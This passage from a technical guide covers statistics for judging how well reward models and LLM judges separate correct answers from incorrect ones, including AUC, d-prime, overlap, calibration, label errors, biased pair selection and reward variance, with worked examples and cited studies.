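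Cumulative curves don't require choosing bins or a bandwidth. For each cut-off, they show the share of each group that scores at or below it. That share is 1 − TPR for correct answers and 1 − FPR for incorrect ones, so the vertical gap between the curves is TPR − FPR. In the first section's example with eight answers, three of the four incorrect answers and one of the four correct ones score below 5.5. The gap there is 0.5, the largest at any cut-off, so this cut-off gives the highest accuracy, 75%. Separate peaks are harder to see in cumulative curves, so it helps to draw a histogram as well.

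A plot of whole-number grades should have one bar per grade. The overlap is then a sum over the grades, as *How do my distributions differ?* notes, and no smoothing is necessary. But rounding can create overlap. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both get a 4 if the score is the most likely grade, but their probability-weighted averages, from the previous section, are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the average for this reason. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that a finer scale raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.

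An average grade can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that a judge's probabilities sometimes have more than one peak, especially on finer scales. If a judge splits its probability about evenly between 1 and 5, its average grade is near 3, which it may almost never give. Saving the probability of every grade makes it possible to find such cases later.

### How the choice of pairs flatters an evaluator

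Plotting scores from an existing set of labelled pairs can make the overlap look much smaller than it is if the two answers in each pair differ in ways that have little to do with correctness. Many developers already have such a set and may use it instead of collecting new scores.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 ways of choosing correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems. The mathematics part of RewardBench pairs human-written solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. The human solutions average 219 tokens (the word pieces that language models process) and the machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model that only favored short answers would do well on these pairs.

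To see which designs were informative, Kim and colleagues measured how far the scores of 14 reward models diverged from true accuracy as best-of-N selected from more and more answers. They then checked how well accuracy on each set of pairs predicted this divergence. An $r^2$ of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one. These are results for one of their two generators:

| Correct answer | Incorrect answers | $r^2$ |
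|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

Restyled versions of one incorrect answer were a poor substitute for a variety of incorrect answers. With three versions of a single GPT-4o answer, $r^2$ was 0.21, compared with 0.92 for incorrect answers from three randomly chosen models.

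Pairing strong models with weak ones has a similar effect. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) had 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, answer each of about 246,000 prompts. A judge graded every answer from 1 to 5, and they paired the highest- and lowest-graded answers to each prompt. The average grades were 4.90 and 1.13, and 97.9% of pairs were at least two points apart. One model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied 38% of the lowest-graded answers. Xu and colleagues built these pairs for training, where a wide gap can be useful. Using them as evidence that the judge separates good answers from bad would be circular, because the judge's own grades selected them.

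In the GSM8K experiment from *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (May 2026), described at the start of the previous section, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily even after a filter that favored the reward model. The researchers required a margin of 2 points to exclude pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the correctness labels. The remaining correct answers averaged about 25 and the incorrect ones about 15. Picking the highest-scoring wrong answer makes the reward model look worse, while the margin filter makes it look better, so neither distribution shows how the reward model would score ordinary answers.

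The normal model from the previous section gives a sense of what filtering does. Take an evaluator with a d-prime of 1, and discard every random pair that it misorders:

| | All pairs | Misordered pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 76% | 100% |
| Best cut-off accuracy | 69% | 81% |
| Overlap | 62% | 37% |

The evaluator is the same in both columns. The filter hides all its ranking errors, but even with the best cut-off, the evaluator still misjudges about one in five of the remaining answers.

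### Label errors

A wrong label puts an answer's score in the wrong distribution. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect answers, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. Each distribution then contains 950 scores that belong there and 50 that belong in the other.

If the errors are unrelated to the scores, it is easy to work out the damage. Let $A$ be the true AUC, and draw one answer from each labelled group. Both labels are right with probability 0.95², and the chance that the higher score belongs to the answer labelled correct is then $A$. Both labels are wrong with probability 0.05², which turns the chance into $1-A$. In the remaining 9.5% of cases, the two answers are really of the same kind, so the chance is one half. Altogether:

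$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.9025A + 0.0025(1-A) + 0.0475 = 0.9A + 0.05$$

The mixing also shrinks the difference between the two densities to 90% of its true size at every score. Applied to the normal model, this gives:

| True AUC | Measured AUC | Best cut-off accuracy, true → measured | Overlap, true → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 82% → 79% | 36% → 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 95% → 91% | 10% → 19% |
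| 1.00 | 0.95 | 100% → 95% | 0% → 10% |

The better the evaluator, the more it loses. Even a perfect one can't get a measured AUC above 0.95.

Label errors do more damage when one group is much smaller than the other. If a generator gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, the answers labelled incorrect will include 95 that are incorrect and 45 that are correct. Almost a third of the "incorrect" distribution is then correct answers, and even a perfect evaluator has a measured AUC of only 0.84.

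In practice, label errors are often correlated with the scores. The coding benchmark HumanEval labels a program correct if it passes a set of tests, and HumanEval+ adds more tests to catch mistakes the original ones miss. Using HumanEval+ results as the correct labels, Iyengar found that the original tests had a false positive rate of 31% on programs by GPT-4o. If a reward model also overrates those plausible but wrong programs, the wrong labels will agree with its inflated scores, and the reward model will look better than it is.

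Relabelling a random sample from each group gives a fairer estimate of the label error rate than rereading only the highest-scoring "incorrect" answers and the lowest-scoring "correct" ones. Label errors are easiest to find among these answers, but correcting only their labels removes the errors that make the evaluator look worse and leaves the ones that make it look better.

### When the generator or the evaluator changes

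Changing the evaluator, the generator or the set of questions can shift the two distributions. For example, *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) found substantially more overlap for hard problems than for easy ones on the MATH benchmark.

Stroebl and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that were better at writing programs also had higher false positive rates on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, meaning that more of their wrong programs passed the tests. In October 2026, Iyengar replicated the result, using extended tests to determine which programs were correct. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the rank correlation between accuracy and false positive rate was 0.97, and the false positive rate rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across ten models on the extended version of MBPP, the correlation was 0.95.

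Iyengar traced the effect in reward models to the cut-off. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems more often when the answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than when they came from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then set a separate cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these cut-offs, only 9 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about the number expected by chance.

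The stronger generator's answers score higher, whether right or wrong. Suppose the weaker generator's correct answers average 2 and its incorrect ones 0, while the stronger generator's average 3 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. A cut-off of 1 accepts 16% of the weaker generator's incorrect answers but 50% of the stronger one's. Raising the cut-off to 2 for the stronger generator restores the 16%, but a fixed set of pass/fail tests has no cut-off to adjust.

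Moving the cut-off may not be enough. In Shum and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, the verifier's AUC was lower for the stronger of two coding models. Adding a constant to every score from a generator leaves the AUC unchanged, so the stronger model's correct and incorrect answers must have been harder to separate at any cut-off.

Replacing the evaluator also changes the measurement, sometimes in ways that an average hides. Xu and colleagues tested three judges on RewardBench 2 with the same grading instructions. Qwen3-235B and the newer, much smaller Qwen3.6-27B scored almost the same overall (76.1% and 76.5%), but they scored 76.0% and 87.1% on the Ties questions, which depend on the margins between scores as well as their order. The third judge, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 44.0% on Ties.

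A newer or larger judge isn't reliably better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs, from 46% to 62%. But on another dataset, the 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than the 1.7-billion one. No step from one MiniMax release to the next made a statistically significant difference.

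Yang and colleagues also recommend logging how the software handles replies it can't read. In one of their experiments, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and they had no record of how often this happened. A similar default could create a false peak in a plot of scores, for instance if the software recorded every unreadable grade as a 0.

Each score is worth storing with its answer and the exact model version, prompt and settings. If the judge changes, the developer can rescore the stored answers and reuse their labels, but a new generator requires new answers and labels.

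## Choose a statistic for the separation

A plot shows whether the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlap, but comparing several evaluators, or tracking one over time, requires a number. The common statistics can disagree because each leaves out some information about the scores. An example with ten scored answers shows how.

| Answers | Scores |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 |
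| Incorrect | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

All ten answers form one pool here, regardless of question. The same statistics can differ when computed within each question, because part of a pooled AUC may come from ranking easy questions above hard ones, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) points out.

### AUC

The AUC is calculated by comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one. The correct answers at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each outscore all five incorrect ones, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and the one at 0.45 outscores three. That makes 22 of 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88, or a pairwise accuracy of 88%. The lowest possible AUC is 0, which means every incorrect answer scores above every correct one.

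Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, suggest calling an AUC between 0.85 and 0.95 "strong". Even so, the best cut-off misclassifies two of these ten answers. The AUC also does not measure the margins between scores, and it averages over every cut-off, including those no developer would use.

### Difference of means and d-prime

The correct answers average 0.74 and the incorrect ones 0.36, a gap of 0.38. A gap is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) scored the options in 500 four-way multiple-choice questions using a language model's internal activations. Correct options averaged only 0.034 higher than incorrect ones, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. Yet the correct option had the highest score on 69.3% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected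 from guessing.

D-prime solves the problem of units by dividing the gap by the standard deviation. If the two groups have different standard deviations, $s_1$ for correct answers and $s_0$ for incorrect ones, a common choice is to average their squares:

$$d_a = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the mean scores. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.21 and 0.24, so $d_a$ is 0.38/0.226, or about 1.7. $d_a$ is 0 when the means are equal and negative when incorrect answers score higher on average. It has no upper limit.

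*Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) compares $d_a$ with two other versions of d-prime for unequal spreads. One, $d_e$, divides the difference between the means by the plain average of the two standard deviations. The other, $d_b$, is the d-prime at which two normal distributions of equal spread would allow the same accuracy as the best possible rule could reach on an equal mix of the two groups. All three agree when the spreads are equal.

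The verifier scores in *UniScale* show how much the choice matters. Correct answers had a mean score of 0.882 and a standard deviation of 0.183, while incorrect answers had a mean of 0.596 and a standard deviation of 0.293. The difference between the means is 1.56 times the correct answers' standard deviation, but only 0.97 times the incorrect answers'. The three compromises differ much less, at 1.17 for $d_a$, 1.20 for $d_e$ and 1.28 for $d_b$ if both distributions are normal.

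A practical reason to prefer $d_a$ is that the formula AUC = $\Phi(d_a/\sqrt{2})$ holds for normal scores even when the spreads differ. For the *UniScale* scores, it gives an AUC of 0.80, and the measured AUC was 0.807. This agreement is surprisingly close given that a normal curve with the correct answers' mean and spread would put about a quarter of them above 1, the maximum score.

### The largest J, or Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

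Youden's J is the TPR minus the FPR at one cut-off. Three quite different cut-offs give the ten answers the same J:

| Cut-off | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

No cut-off does better, so the largest J is 0.6. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the best cut-off has an accuracy of (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%. The largest J usually equals the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. Both measures range from 0 to 1. They differ only for an evaluator that ranks answers backwards, because the distance ignores which curve is higher.

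The largest J describes only one point on the ROC curve. It also tends to be too high in small samples, because it uses whichever cut-off happened to work best on the data. If the ten scores had been in random order, the largest J would have averaged 0.31 and reached 0.6 in 18% of cases, while the AUC would have averaged 0.5 and reached 0.88 in only 3% of cases. With 500 independent scores in each group, the largest J would average about 0.04 by chance.

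### Overlap coefficient

The overlap coefficient, the area under both densities, runs from 0 to 1. For the ten answers, with bins of width 0.25 and scores on a boundary going into the upper bin, it is the sum of the last column:

| Bin | Share of correct answers | Share of incorrect answers | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
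| 0.75 to 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The overlap is therefore 0.4. With bins of width 0.5 it rises to 0.6, and with bins of width 0.1 it drops to 0, since no bin then contains answers of both kinds. Two bins of width 0.5 show only which side of 0.5 each score is on, so they can't be used to assess other cut-offs. A cut-off at 0.5 has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4, which is worse than the best cut-offs.

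Even with smooth curves, the estimated overlap depends on the method. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* compares the exam scores of 22 male and 59 female students. The formula for normal distributions of equal spread gives an overlap of 0.91, but kernel density curves give 0.66. Some of that difference reflects the actual shapes of the distributions, and some may be noise.

The overlap also doesn't depend on which group of answers scores higher. An evaluator that scores every incorrect answer above every correct one has an overlap of 0, the same as a perfect evaluator.

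### Why the overlap and the largest J are closely related

Let $f$ be the density of correct answers' scores and $g$ that of incorrect answers' scores. The smaller of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is $(a+b)/2 - |a-b|/2$. Applying this at every score and integrating gives

$$\int \min(f,g)\,dx = \frac{1+1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\int |f-g|\,dx = 1 - \text{TV},$$

because each density has a total area of 1. TV is the total variation distance, defined as half the area between the two curves. *The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering* (2026) credits this identity to Schmid and Schmidt (2006).

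TV is also the largest difference that any set of scores can give between the share of correct answers in the set and the share of incorrect answers in it. This connects TV to cut-offs. The difference is largest for the set of all scores at which $f$ is greater than $g$, where it equals the area between the two curves. Since $f - g$ integrates to 0, the area where it is positive equals the area where it is negative, so each is half of the total area between the curves, which is TV.

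J is the same difference when the set consists of all scores above a cut-off. It can't exceed TV, so 1 minus the largest J is at least the overlap. The two are equal if the scores at which $f$ exceeds $g$ are exactly those above some cut-off. This is always the case when $f/g$ never falls as the score rises.

That condition has a simple interpretation. If a share $\pi$ of all answers is correct, the chance that an answer with score $x$ is correct is

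$$\frac{\pi f(x)}{\pi f(x) + (1-\pi)\, g(x)},$$

which rises and falls with $f/g$. So when a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, the overlap equals 1 minus the largest J. Gneiting and Vogel prove that this condition is equivalent to having a concave ROC curve, one that never gets steeper from left to right. A slightly weaker condition is enough for the equality. Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo (2026), in *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient*, cite a proof that it holds if the two densities cross only once.

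Suppose, however, that an evaluator scores all correct programs between 4 and 6. Half of the incorrect programs are plainly broken and score below 4, and the other half are polished but subtly wrong and score above 6. The overlap is 0 because no score occurs in both groups. But the best cut-off, at 4, accepts every correct program and half of the incorrect ones, so the largest J is only 0.5. The AUC is also 0.5, and if both groups' scores are symmetric about 5, the mean gap and $d_a$ are 0.

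Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues consider overlap measures more informative than J when one cut-off can't capture the difference between two distributions. In this example, the overlap shows that the scores contain information, but a filter that accepts everything above a cut-off can't use it, and best-of-N would favor the subtly wrong programs. Das and Geisler show that even when choosing between two items, the optimal rule picks the one with the larger ratio $f/g$, which may not have the higher score. A developer who finds an overlap well below 1 minus the largest J should therefore look at the plot before choosing a rule.

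Unequal spread alone may make little difference between the overlap and 1 minus the largest J. Normal curves with the means and spreads from *UniScale* cross twice, but the second crossing is at 1.43, beyond the top of the scale. The overlap is 0.52, and the two values differ by about 0.001.

### Partial AUC, for evaluators whose ROC curves cross

The partial AUC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually from an FPR of 0 up to some limit $a$. It ranges from 0 to $a$. For the ten answers and a limit of 0.2, the TPR stays at 0.6 throughout, so the area is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing by the limit gives 0.60, the average TPR over that range. The Python library scikit-learn instead rescales the area so that guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect evaluator gets 1, which gives 0.78 here. A published partial AUC is hard to interpret without both the limit and the scaling.

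Two evaluators can have the same AUC but suit different uses. Suppose evaluator A gives a 9 to 60 of 100 correct answers and a 5 to everything else. Evaluator B gives a 1 to 60 of 100 incorrect answers and a 5 to everything else.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 score 9, 40 score 5 | 100 score 5 |
| Incorrect answers | 100 score 5 | 40 score 5, 60 score 1 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
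| Largest J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overlap | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average TPR for FPR up to 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.125 |

A's ROC curve rises vertically to a TPR of 0.6, then runs straight to the top right corner. B's runs straight from the bottom left corner to an FPR of 0.4 and a TPR of 1, then along the top. A has the higher TPR until the curves cross at an FPR of 0.29, and B has the higher TPR after that.

A is better when accepting a wrong answer does a lot of harm, for instance when a developer adds answers to a training set without further checks. Accepting only A's 9s yields 60 correct answers and no incorrect ones. A also suits best-of-N, which depends mainly on the top of the score range. B is better for screening answers before a slow but reliable check, such as expert review. Discarding B's 1s removes 60 incorrect answers and no correct ones.

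The partial AUC shows this difference clearly, while the AUC, the largest J and the overlap do not show it. But someone has to choose the limit for the partial AUC, and a different limit may reverse the ranking. A narrow range also leaves little data. In a sample with 160 incorrect answers, the part of the curve with an FPR below 1% depends on the one or two incorrect answers that scored highest.

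### What happens when the scale changes

Rescaling can change some of these statistics even when it leaves the order of the answers alone. Replacing each of the ten scores $r$ with the odds $r/(1-r)$, for example, turns 0.95 into 19 and 0.10 into 0.11:

| Statistic | Original scores | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Largest J | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Partial AUC, FPR up to 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
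| Difference of means | 0.38 | 6.04 |
| D-prime ($d_a$) | 1.68 | 1.13 |
| Overlap, bins of width 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first three statistics depend only on the ROC curve, which stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores, as *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) notes. Rounding isn't strictly increasing, since it can create ties.

The exact overlap also stays the same if the rescaling is smooth. Stretching part of the scale to twice its width halves the height of both densities there, so the area they share doesn't change. The binned overlap changes only because the bins don't stretch with the scores.

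D-prime stays the same under a change of units, such as multiplying every score by 10, but not under a change of shape like the one above. An alternative version, $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$, stays the same under both and is 1.66 for the ten answers on either scale. The raw difference of means is unsuitable for comparing reward models because their scales are arbitrary, but it matters for a single evaluator when a later step uses the size of the scores.

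### Discrimination and calibration

All of the statistics so far measure discrimination, how well the scores tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Calibration, whether scores are accurate as probabilities, is a separate property. To see how far apart the two can be, suppose a generator writes 200 answers, of which 120 are correct, and two verifiers score them:

| | Verifier C | Verifier D |
|---|---|---|
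| Higher score | 0.30, for 120 answers (all correct) | 0.65, for 100 answers (65 correct) |
| Lower score | 0.20, for 80 answers (none correct) | 0.55, for 100 answers (55 correct) |
| AUC | 1 | 0.55 |
| Overlap | 0 | 0.90 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.50 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.31 | 0.24 |

C separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly but its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, while D's scores are exactly right as probabilities but barely separate the answers. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the mean score and the share of correct answers within groups of similarly scored answers, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower is better for both. Because the Brier score reflects calibration as well as discrimination,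 D's calibration gives it a lower Brier score than C, even though D is nearly useless as a filter.

Real verifiers can differ in the same way. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, scored a small model's answers to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. A small network that read that model's internal activations had an AUC of 0.884, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters had one of 0.883, but their expected calibration errors were 0.12 and 0.22 respectively. The difference in calibration error is less certain than it looks, because the small network's calibration error had a standard deviation of 0.06 across five training runs.

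Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor separation. Anyone with labelled answers can replace C's 0.30 with 1 and its 0.20 with 0, but changing the values of D's two scores won't separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Gneiting and Vogel describe a general method for recalibrating scores, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which goes through the answers in order of score. Wherever a group with a higher score has a smaller share of correct answers than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined share of correct answers as the new score.

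The algorithm gives 0 to the three lowest-scoring of the ten answers, 0.5 to the four in the middle (0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70), and 1 to the three highest. The AUC rises from 0.88 to 0.92 because pairs that were in the wrong order are now ties. The largest J is still 0.6. The overlap is now exactly 0.4, and calculating it requires no choice of bins because a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. These figures overstate the separation because the algorithm was fitted to the same ten labels used to evaluate it, so a fair test requires new answers.

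A recalibrated verifier also stays calibrated only while the base rate stays the same. If verifier D scored a generator that was right 30% of the time instead of 60%, with the same score distributions for correct and incorrect answers, only 35% of the answers scoring 0.65 would be correct, though the AUC would still be 0.55.

Some verifiers have both problems, and testing only how well they select answers can miss them. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that seemed equally good at picking the best of several coding attempts. One gave many successful attempts low scores and many failed attempts high scores, so its score distributions for the two groups overlapped. It was also often overconfident or underconfident.

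### Which statistic to use

| Purpose | Statistic | Unchanged by an increasing rescaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how well evaluators rank answers, with no particular cut-off in mind | AUC | Yes |
| Find the best accuracy of a single cut-off when half of the answers are correct | Largest J | Yes |
| Compare evaluators when very few false positives are acceptable | Partial AUC, with its limit | Yes |
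| Detect differences that a single cut-off would miss | Overlap coefficient, with a plot | Yes in theory, no with fixed bins |
| Use the formulas for normal scores | $d_a$ | Only if the rescaling is linear |
| Describe the size of the gap in the evaluator's own units | Difference of means, with both standard deviations | No |
| Read a score as a probability | Expected calibration error | No |

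## Check how widely the scores are spread, and why

D-prime compares the gap between correct and incorrect answers with the spread of the scores, but it doesn't show what causes the spread. Scores should differ between correct and incorrect answers, but they can also differ among equally good answers, for instance if the evaluator gives longer ones higher scores. They can change when the evaluator scores the same answer again, which is noise. An evaluator may also use only part of its scale, such as the grades from 7 to 9, which compresses all the differences.

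These problems need different remedies. Averaging repeated scores reduces noise, for example, but does nothing about a preference for long answers.

### Splitting the variance into parts

Suppose a judge scores four answers to one question twice each:

| Answer | First score | Second score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| B (correct) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C (incorrect) | 7 | 5 | 6 |
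| D (incorrect) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The eight scores average 5.5, and their variance, the average squared distance from 5.5, is 7.25. It has three parts:

| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against incorrect answers | The group averages, 7 and 4, each lie 1.5 from 5.5 | 2.25 | 31% |
| Equally good answers | Each answer's average lies 2 from its group's average | 4 | 55% |
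| Repeated scoring | Each score lies 1 from its answer's average | 1 | 14% |

Less than a third of the variance reflects correctness. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is correct, and the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers are $m_1$ and $m_0$, the general formula is

$$\text{total variance} = \pi(1-\pi)(m_1-m_0)^2 + V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{noise}},$$

where $V_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance of the answers' averages within each group and $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of repeated scores for one answer. D-prime in the example is $3/\sqrt{4+1}$, or 1.34. Averaging a large number of scores per answer would remove the noise and raise it to $3/\sqrt{4}$, or 1.5, but no further.

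The shares depend on the proportion of correct answers as well as on the judge. If 90% of the answers were correct and the two score distributions stayed the same, the first part would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 3², or 0.81, and its share would drop from 31% to 14%.

Compression isn't a separate part of the variance because it shrinks the other parts. If the judge reduced every difference between scores to a third of its size, all three parts would fall to a ninth of theirs, and their shares of the total and the AUC would stay the same. But the noise may not shrink with the differences between answers. If the noise stayed at 1, only 15% of the variance would reflect correctness.

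With real data, an average of a few repeated scores still contains noise, so this simple calculation overstates the spread among answers. Standard analysis-of-variance software corrects for this.

### Too little spread makes training slow

Reinforcement learning makes answers that score above average more likely, so the scores for a prompt need to differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (NeurIPS 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one generator's answers to one prompt. When this variance is low, training is slow even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

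Suppose a generator gives two answers to a prompt equally often and has a separate adjustable weight for each. The gradient for each weight, which determines how fast training changes it, is the answer's probability times its score minus the average score, or 0.5 × (score − average). If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the gradients are 0.2 and −0.2. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the gradients are 0.005 and −0.005, so training starts 40 times more slowly, even though the answers are in the same order. Researchers call the second training objective flat, because changing the weights barely changes the average score.

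The main theorem covers ordinary language models, which generate one token at a time. Let $V$ be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$. This holds for true quality as well as for the reward model's own score. Shrinking every score difference by a factor of 1,000 divides $V$ by a million, which multiplies this minimum time by 100. The proof shows that when $V$ is small, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. It assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

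Accuracy can't make up for low variance. A second theorem, proved for generators with a separate weight for each answer, shows that for any starting generator, a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can make it fast. The inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher than the rest, so the generator soon learns to produce that answer, even though the model misorders most other pairs.

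*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the generator and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixes of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt.

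| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The researchers first rescaled each model's scores to have a variance of 1 across all prompts. ArmoRM's 0.256 therefore means that about a quarter of the variance in its scores comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

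Training with the shrunken scores raised true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, a less accurate reward model did better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, though, quality under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could fall, because the generator learned to exploit their errors.

After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. But these figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate with low variance. In four variations of the experiment, reward variance predicted the gain in the reward model's own score (correlations of 0.66 to 0.94) better than it predicted the gain in true quality (0.26 to 0.41).

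Reward variance also depends on the generator. A reward model may separate one generator's answers well but give nearly equal scores to the answers that another generator usually writes. The researchers trained several generators with four public reward models and measured the gain in true quality:

| Reward model (RewardBench accuracy) | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the researchers | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
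|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9%) | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4%) | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5%) | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4%) | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best choice for one version of Llama-3.2-1B, where its reward variance was 0.600, and the worst for the other, where it was 0.299. But some of the differences in the table are small. When the researchers switched to group relative policy optimization, described in the first section, the gains for the fine-tuned Llama ranged only from 0.274 to 0.290.

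RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three generators, and the scores it gave rose the most in training. It never produced the largest gain in true quality, because it was the least accurate of the four reward models on the generators' answers.

### Spread among equally good answers

High variance is useful only if it comes from real differences in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variance among equally good answers does harm, because the generator learns to produce whatever the reward model happens to prefer. They propose measuring the two kinds of variance separately. Let $u$ be an answer's true quality, $r$ its score, and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance, so that smaller score differences count as ties. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

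$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big),$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

Discriminative ability is pairwise accuracy with a required margin. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs that the reward model treats as equal. A benchmark can't measure specificity if every pair has a better and a worse answer.

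One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" from the first section, which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, at −18.8. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83% on this question but a specificity of only 25%. With a tolerance suited to its smaller scale, ArmoRM had 58% and 19%.

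Specificity can be poor even when discriminative ability is perfect. The reward model from the second section, whose errors are always smaller than half the spacing between quality levels, ranks every pair of unequal answers correctly but almost never gives two equally good answers exactly the same score. Counting scores within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other as equal reduces this problem, but it also counts some unequal answers as equal. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and $\varepsilon$ is expressed as a fraction of the spacing, the scores of two equally good answers differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and the scores of answers one level apart are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability $\varepsilon^2/2$.

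| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 97% | 44% | 70% |
| 1/2 | 88% | 75% | 81% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |

No tolerance gives a better average than 5/6, or 83%. Rounding every score to the nearest quality level would give 100% on both measures, but it requires knowing where the levels are.

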